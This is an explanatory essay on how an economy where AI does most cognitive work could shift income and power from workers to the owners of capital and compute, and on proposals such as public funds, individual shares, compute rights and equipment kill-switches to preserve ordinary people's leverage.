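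A reader who replied to *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong made the related objection that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to prove anything about oil. This is a good objection, and it applies equally to people who cite Norway as reassurance. The reader also doubted that AI would become able to do every job and then stop improving before it became dangerous in other ways. That doubt is about a different danger and does not reduce the problem of governments' incentives.

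### People who can refuse orders

Police officers and soldiers are the workers a repressive government needs most. If it needs thousands of people to carry out its orders, it has to worry about how many of them will obey. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, and the security forces, who had prepared to stop them, held back. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

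Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer officers a year after buying facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The change was small, and these departments were far from replacing their officers. Drago and Laine expect armies to need the cooperation of fewer people too, but they are unsure whether this would make coups easier, because a government could program AI soldiers to obey only authorised commands.

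*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues the opposite, that AI will make authoritarian governments less secure in the long run. AI agents do not fear punishment, so threats can't keep them loyal, and the same technology would leave many citizens with no work and little to lose. The second point fits the African evidence, where phones led to more protest only when the economy was doing badly. But the protesters in that study faced human police, and their governments could not yet use facial recognition on crowds.

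## An economy in which AI does most of the work

Striking workers and soldiers who refuse orders have leverage only while someone needs their work. Economists have begun to study a limiting case in which most people have lost that leverage. In it, AI supplies almost any amount of cognitive work, such as planning, writing, designing and deciding, while chips, power stations and land stay scarce. No economy works this way yet, but the case is useful because everyone in it has a capable assistant, so people's incomes depend mostly on what else they have.

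### Cheap thinking and scarce machines

Economists often describe production with a formula that gives output for any combination of inputs. A common one is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

*Y* = (*aK*ʳ + (1 − *a*)*H*ʳ)¹ᐟʳ, where *r* = 1 − 1/*σ*.

*Y* is output, *K* is physical capital and *H* is cognitive work, whether people or AI do it. The weight *a* is capital's share of income when there is one unit of each input. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily firms can replace one input with the other. If cognitive work becomes 1% more expensive relative to machines, firms use about *σ*% less of it per machine. When *σ* is zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When *σ* is below 1, the input that becomes relatively more plentiful gets a smaller share of income, and when *σ* is above 1, it gets a larger share.

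If *σ* is 0.5 and *a* is 0.4, the formula simplifies to *Y* = 1/(0.4/*K* + 0.6/*H*). In a competitive market, a unit of each input earns what one more unit would add to output. The table keeps physical capital at one unit and increases cognitive work.

| Cognitive work | Output | Total pay for cognitive work | Capital's income | Pay per unit of cognitive work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
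| 2 | 1.43 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 2.17 | 0.28 | 1.89 | 0.03 |

Doubling cognitive work raises output by 43%, but nearly all of the gain goes to the owners of capital. When cognitive work increases tenfold, total pay for it falls to less than half its original level. Output can never exceed 2.5 times its starting level, however much cognitive work is available, because there is a limited number of machines to carry out the plans.

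Total pay for cognitive work includes what AI owners earn. If people still supply one unit and AI supplies the other nine, people get about 0.03, compared with 0.60 before.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, reach a similar result with a more detailed model. In their model, income from AI services may soar at first, but as AI outgrows the hardware it runs on, its share of income falls towards zero and the share going to chips, robots and other physical capital rises towards 100%. This would also hurt the makers of AI assistants. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so the owners of the data centres would collect most of the income unless the two companies kept a lead that rivals couldn't copy.

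### Building more machines

The example has only one unit of capital. Suppose instead that companies increase it to ten units, matching the ten units of cognitive work. Output rises to 10, and each unit of cognitive work earns 0.60 again. People supply one of those units, so they earn 0.60 as they did at the start, but this is now 6% of all income instead of 60%. The owners of AI get 5.4 and the owners of machines get 4. If companies increase capital to only two units, people get 0.09.

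Ordinary people's pay therefore depends on how fast physical capital grows compared with AI, but their share of income falls either way. Companies can build a chip factory in a few years, but getting a large power connection sometimes takes longer, and the supply of land can't grow much.

A higher elasticity shifts the share of income from the owners of physical capital to the owners of AI. An elasticity of 2 would mean that software could largely make up for missing machines, for example by getting far more out of the existing ones. If *σ* is 2 and capital stays at one unit, ten units of cognitive work raise output to 5.28. The owners of physical capital get 0.92, which is more than before but only 17% of income. Most of the rest goes to the owners of AI. People who supply one unit of cognitive work get 0.44, still less than the 0.60 they got before.

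Nobody knows this elasticity for an economy in which AI does most of the work. Economists have mostly measured a different one, how easily machines replace human workers.

### What copying a worker would cost

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo works out where wages would settle if AI could do every kind of work, given enough compute. Wages would be at most the value of the compute needed to do the same work. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic.

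Suppose the chips needed to do an hour of an accountant's work could instead produce something worth $30. An employer would pay a human accountant up to $30 an hour, because hiring her frees the chips for that other use. If a better program can do her work with half as many chips, the limit falls to $15. Scarcity of chips raises both their owners' income and the limit on her wage.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, without which the economy can't keep growing, from supplementary work. Growing food, producing energy and doing science are probably bottlenecks. Hospitality, the arts and perhaps academic economics are supplementary. As compute grows, the economy automates every bottleneck, though people may still work alongside the machines. Some supplementary work stays human, but usually because enough people already do it cheaply, so it doesn't push up pay.

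In the simplest version, output becomes proportional to the economy's compute plus the compute it would take to copy all its workers. Labour's share is the second quantity divided by the sum, so it falls towards zero as compute grows. Estimates of a human brain's computing power run from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. At the low end, copying eight billion people would take about 8 × 10²⁵ operations a second. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10²² in 2025. Compute would have to grow about 8,000-fold, or double thirteen times, to bring labour's share down to half. But a program may need far less computing power than a brain to do the same job, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic, and then the share would fall much sooner.

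The same paper also considers tasks that are easy for people and hard for computers, such as walking over rough ground or handling a loose cable. If essential physical work takes enough compute to copy, people could go on doing it for a long time and keep a share of a growing economy. Electricians would then be in a much stronger position than accountants.

Restrepo also argues that total wages would be higher than in an economy without AI. If a typical 1% of workers moved to an island with no AI, they could produce what they used to and earn their old wages. In a competitive economy, moving people around can't raise total output, so their work in the AI economy must already be worth at least as much.

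Workers need land to use the outside option in this argument. Suppose a family grows food worth 50 on land it rents for 20. If a company will pay 60 for the same land to power a data centre, the family can't afford to stay. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if land or energy is scarce, but replies that AI would help expand their supply, and that wages and rents together would still rise. But higher rents help only landowners, and a typical tenant owns no land.

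In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) add that he compares full automation with no automation, whereas workers will want to know how full automation compares with today. They cite evidence that wages fall when machines take over the most expert parts of a job. They also doubt that pay would still reflect what people's work is worth if the owners of AI companies gained overwhelming political power.

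### A smooth decline or a sudden one

The shift to this economy could be gradual or abrupt. If compute is the main limit, Restrepo expects companies to automate tasks one at a time as chips become available, with total wages rising. If software is the main limit, a company that works out how to automate a job can do it everywhere at once. Workers in that job suddenly lose their wage premium, while people whose tasks AI can't yet do may earn a lot for a while.

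In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh found that wages can stay high while labour is scarce relative to capital, then drop sharply before AI can do everything. High wages during the transition would therefore be weak evidence about how it will end. A union that waited for wages to fall before bargaining over automation might be too late.

Thompson and colleagues expected the need for compute to slow automation. One of their examples was ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, where the best AI scored 16% in 2025 and the average person scored 62%. AI models have since passed the human average, so this example no longer supports their case, though cost may still delay automation in other jobs.

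### What money could buy

Rudolf Laine, who later co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, argued in an earlier essay that AI would make money more powerful by letting it buy talent. Today a rich person who wants to build rockets has to find the best engineers, recognise them and persuade them to come. Laine's example is Blue Origin, which Jeff Bezos founded in 2000 with billions of dollars but which is now far behind SpaceX, founded two years later. Although anyone will be able to rent a copy of the best engineer once AI does the engineering, only rich investors will be able to rent ten thousand copies.

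Laine worried that people without money would lose their main way of rising in society, which is to be unusually good at something. A venture capital fund might start hundreds of AI-run companies instead of backing an unknown founder. The people who were rich at the start would stay rich, and so would their children. He didn't expect most people to be poor, and he thought governments could easily afford to pay everyone an income.

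This argument is stronger for some kinds of capital than others. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, point out that a cheap house, the main asset of many American families, does nothing to help build or run chips and robots. For the price of the median American house, about $411,000, a buyer could get more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which might be more useful in an economy full of solar panels. (Philip Trammell is an economist and Dwarkesh Patel hosts a popular podcast.)

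### Piketty's spiral

Trammell and Patel's title refers to *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), in which the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and get better returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because as people accumulated more machines, each machine became less valuable and the workers who used them became more valuable. AI could end this check on concentration if it lets machines work without people.

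The CES formula can illustrate the difference if *K* now stands for all capital, including AI and robots, and human labour replaces *H*. Suppose labour stays at one unit while capital grows tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, pay rises from 0.60 to 1.46, and capital's income falls from 0.40 to 0.10. With an elasticity of 2, pay rises to 1.12 and capital's income rises to 2.36. If capital grows a hundredfold at that higher elasticity, workers get 2.76 out of a total income of 21.16, or 13%.

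Workers in this example earn far more than they did at the start. Trammell and Patel accept that wages could be very high in a fully automated economy. Their concern is inequality, which would still matter for anything in fixed supply, such as a city-centre flat or influence over an election.

Trammell and Patel expect capital income to go mostly to people who are already wealthy. In 2023 the richest 1% of American households owned 54% of the public company shares that households held, and the poorer half owned 1%. The fastest-growing companies are often private, so small investors can't buy into them. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. The coefficient is 0.42 for American incomes before taxes and benefits, and the highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If all income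 came from capital, the coefficient could reach about 0.95, even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

Poor countries could also lose their best route to growth. They have caught up partly because foreign companies wanted their workers, but robots could do that work anywhere. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of the world's income, so mineral wealth would not make up for the loss.

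That 5% also matters for the claim that land and energy will become the scarce inputs. If the resource share stays low, most income will go to the owners of chips, factories and robots, which investors can keep building. Trammell and Patel expect the share to rise eventually, but perhaps not for a long time.

### Why the labour share might not reach zero

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, agrees that AI could raise capital's share of income but doubts that it would reach 100%. For that to happen, investors would have to find it worthwhile to keep building machines forever. They want a return for waiting of perhaps 3% to 5% a year, and each machine must also earn back the value it loses each year.

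In the example with an elasticity of 2, suppose a unit of capital costs one unit of output and the figures are yearly. An extra unit of capital returns 40% at the start, 24% after capital has grown tenfold, and never less than 16%. If investors need a return of only 10%, they never stop building, and the labour share falls towards zero. If they need 20%, they stop at 36 units, when capital takes 80% of income. Albrecht thinks AI hardware could lose 30% of its value a year as better chips come out, so investors would need about 33%. They would then stop at two units, with just under half of income going to capital.

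Fast progress makes machines better at replacing workers, but it also makes last year's machines obsolete, so the labour share may well settle above zero. But buildings and power lines lose value much more slowly than chips. If capital took 80% of income and people owned shares as unequally as they do now, the economy would also be far more unequal than today's.

Albrecht also objects to Trammell and Patel's remedy, a progressive worldwide tax on capital. If investors refuse to accept a lower return after tax, they build fewer machines until the return before tax rises enough to cover the tax. Workers then have fewer machines to work with and earn less. A worldwide tax would stop investors from moving their money abroad to avoid it, but they could still save less.

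This is a serious problem while most people live on wages, but it matters less as wages become a smaller share of income. Suppose wages have fallen to 5% of total income and a tax raises 10% of total income to share equally. People who own nothing would be better off, at least at first, even if the tax wiped out their wages. Trammell and Patel admit that the economy would grow more slowly.

### Work that people want a person to do

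Even if AI can do every task, customers may prefer a human for some of them. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas expects workers to move into a "relational sector", where customers pay partly for having a person do the work. The transition would resemble the one that took 40% of the American workforce off farms. In a conversation with Trammell on Patel's podcast in June 2026, Imas said such work would hold its value because the number of people is limited.

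Income from human services depends on how the owners of capital spend their money. If they receive 80% of all income and spend a fifth of it on human performers, carers, teachers and hosts, those workers get 16% of all income from them. If they spend a hundredth, the share is 0.8%. Many displaced workers would compete for these jobs, which would hold down pay for workers who weren't in special demand.

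Restrepo doubts that most people would insist on a human. He asks whether a parent would refuse far better medical care for a sick child because a machine provided it. Thompson and colleagues reply that compute can't replace athletes, since spectators come to watch people struggle. Both are probably right about their own example. People could keep paying more for human work in sport, live music and some kinds of care, but a much larger part of today's work, such as bookkeeping or loading lorries, isn't done for an audience.

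### Who gets the forecast

A worker's position depends on who can use AI as well as on what it can do. *Data and Inequality* (Groh, 2026) studies access to data that lets a company predict its own profitability. Companies usually have to order machines months before they know how well their products will sell, but they can hire workers at short notice. A company with the data knows how many machines to order.

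Suppose there are two companies, two machines and two workers, and each machine needs one worker. One company will have plenty of customers and the other none. Without a forecast of demand, each company orders one machine, so the busy company can use only one worker and the other worker has nothing to do. With the forecast, both machines go to the busy company, which hires both workers. Better forecasts raise wages in this case because the machines go where workers can use them.

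If workers can do the job without machines, the busy company that lacks the forecast runs short of machines and hires more workers instead, which pushes up wages. The forecast lets it order enough machines, so it needs fewer workers.

Groh's model combines these effects with the growth in total output from better planning. If the elasticity between capital and labour is 1 or less, wages rise as more companies get the data. If it is between 1 and 1/(1 − *θ*), wages are still higher when every company has the data than when none does. Here *θ*, which is less than 1, measures how much a company's revenue grows when it uses more of everything. If doubling its machines and workers raises revenue by 74%, *θ* is 0.8 and the limit is 5. Groh cites evidence that the elasticity is currently below 1, so wide access should help workers today. In an economy full of capable robots, the elasticity could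 be above the limit.

A monopoly seller of forecasts might not want wide access to them, because forecasts lose value as they spread. Companies that have them bid up the prices of the same inputs. Suppose a forecast is worth $10 to each of 100 companies if they all have it, but $20 each if only 60 do. The seller earns $1,000 by serving all 100 and $1,200 by serving 60, so it raises the price. Groh finds that this effect is strong enough to make a monopolist restrict access when capital and labour are either very poor substitutes or very good ones. Restricting access lowers wages in the first case and raises them in the second.

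The model covers companies that buy forecasts, not people who use assistants, and Groh doesn't test it on data. Still, it gives a reason to watch who gets access to the best AI models. A company could maximise its profit by selling a weaker assistant to everyone and its strongest forecasts to a few large customers.

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, find that a monopoly on AI can protect some workers. In their model, people build the AI without physical capital. As AI improves, the workers it can replace earn less, the earnings of the workers who build it grow faster than the economy, and everyone else's earnings grow at the same rate as the economy. A monopolist charges more for AI, so companies adopt less of it and fewer workers lose their old jobs. But the economy also produces less, which leaves less to share with the workers who do lose their jobs.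 Early on, a tax on the monopolist's profits would not raise enough to compensate them.

### Cash, funds, shares and compute

If people can't rely on wages, they will need another claim on what the economy produces. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, arrange the main proposals by how much control over capital they give ordinary people, from the least (gifts from the rich) to the most (shares in machines that people could physically switch off). The table compares four proposals, including a right to compute, which we added to their list, by what a holder could withhold, what they could sell, and how someone could take the claim away.

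| What people receive | What they could withhold | What they could sell | How they could lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular cash payments | Nothing | Future payments, if the law lets them borrow against them | A vote to cut the budget |
| Dividends from a public fund | Nothing directly, though the government can vote the fund's shares | Nothing | A vote to spend the money on something else |
| Their own shares in companies | Their votes as shareholders | The shares, unless the law forbids it | Confiscation, or new shares that dilute theirs |
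| A right to use compute | Their part of the compute | Their time on the chips | The data centre's owner cuts them off |

Cash is the simplest option. A person can spend it, save it or buy shares with it. Growiec and colleagues warn that a payment fixed in dollars soon stops mattering in a fast-growing economy. A payment equal to 10% of average income today would equal 1% after the economy grows tenfold. They would tie the payment to capital income, but expect capital owners to lobby for slower increases.

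Trammell and Ho note that rich countries already support many people who don't work, especially the elderly, which is some evidence that payments could last. But pensioners vote in large numbers, nearly everyone expects to become one, and pensions come mostly from taxes paid by people whose work the economy needs.

A public fund gives a government votes in the companies it invests in, and dividends even if those companies move abroad. Norway uses its fund to pay for public services, while Alaska pays part of its oil fund's earnings to every resident. In 2016 Alaska's governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's payment, which came to $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The state's supreme court upheld the veto. The state constitution protects the fund itself, but residents had no right to a particular payment from it.

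Individual shares are harder to take back because a government would have to confiscate them from millions of people, but people can sell them. In 1992 Russia gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs for very little or put them into investment funds that collapsed, and a few buyers ended up with the most valuable companies. Growiec and colleagues conclude that nobody should be able to transfer or accumulate individual shares. Alaska Native corporations, which Congress set up in 1971 to settle land claims, have a similar rule that members generally can't sell their shares unless the shareholders vote to allow it.

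The size of the stake matters too. If every American shareholder gave up a tenth of their shares and the government divided these equally among all households, the poorer half would own about 6% of household shares instead of 1%. That would greatly increase their income from capital, but they still could not outvote the richer half. The US government has begun to put $1,000 into an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At a 7% annual return, that would grow to about $3,400 by the time the child turned 18.

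A right to compute would give people a claim on the scarce input. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in 2024 that everyone might get a share of a future model's computing capacity to use, sell or donate. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land. People would need a right to a share of whatever compute exists rather than to particular chips, because chips that lose 30% of their value a year are worth only about a sixth as much after five years. They would still depend on the company running the data centre, much as subscribers do now.

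Governments could also sell permits to build compute and robots and share the proceeds with citizens, a proposal from the AI Futures Project that Growiec and colleagues discuss. Companies would find the permit fee harder to evade than a tax on existing machines, because they would have to pay before building. But citizens would receive cash, while the government would hold the power to refuse a permit.

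### A switch in place of a strike

Trammell and Ho's most extreme proposal is to give each citizen some equipment and a device that can stop it. They compare using the device to going on strike. The first example in this section shows why this could be more effective than an ordinary strike. When AI does nine-tenths of the cognitive work, output falls by only 1.4% if people stop doing the rest, but by almost 9% if they own a tenth of the physical capital and switch it off. Before AI, a strike by everyone would have stopped production completely.

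As with any strike, one person's switch would achieve almost nothing, and some owners would rather keep earning than join in. If the machines run a hospital or a power grid, a dispute or a hacker could also cause deaths. Trammell and Ho acknowledge these risks and intend the idea partly to illustrate how far control could go.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel also suggest that people whom the economy no longer needs might keep some power through their ability to cause damage. This is a worse basis for a bargain than a switch, because a government that feared its citizens would have a strong motive to watch them more closely or disarm them.

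Courts and police would still have to enforce any of these rights, and someone who could overrule the courts could cancel shares as well as payments. Cancelling shares would at least be a visible theft, and it would give millions of people the same grievance. A national scheme would do nothing for people in countries with no AI companies to tax or own. Their governments could buy foreign shares, but the poorest governments have little money to do so.

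The best time to win such rights is probably before people need them. Workers can still strike, governments still depend on income tax, and companies building data centres still want permission from nearby towns. Laine similarly argued that people should secure public support while they have leverage. A law passed early could be repealed later, but its opponents would have to take away something people already owned.
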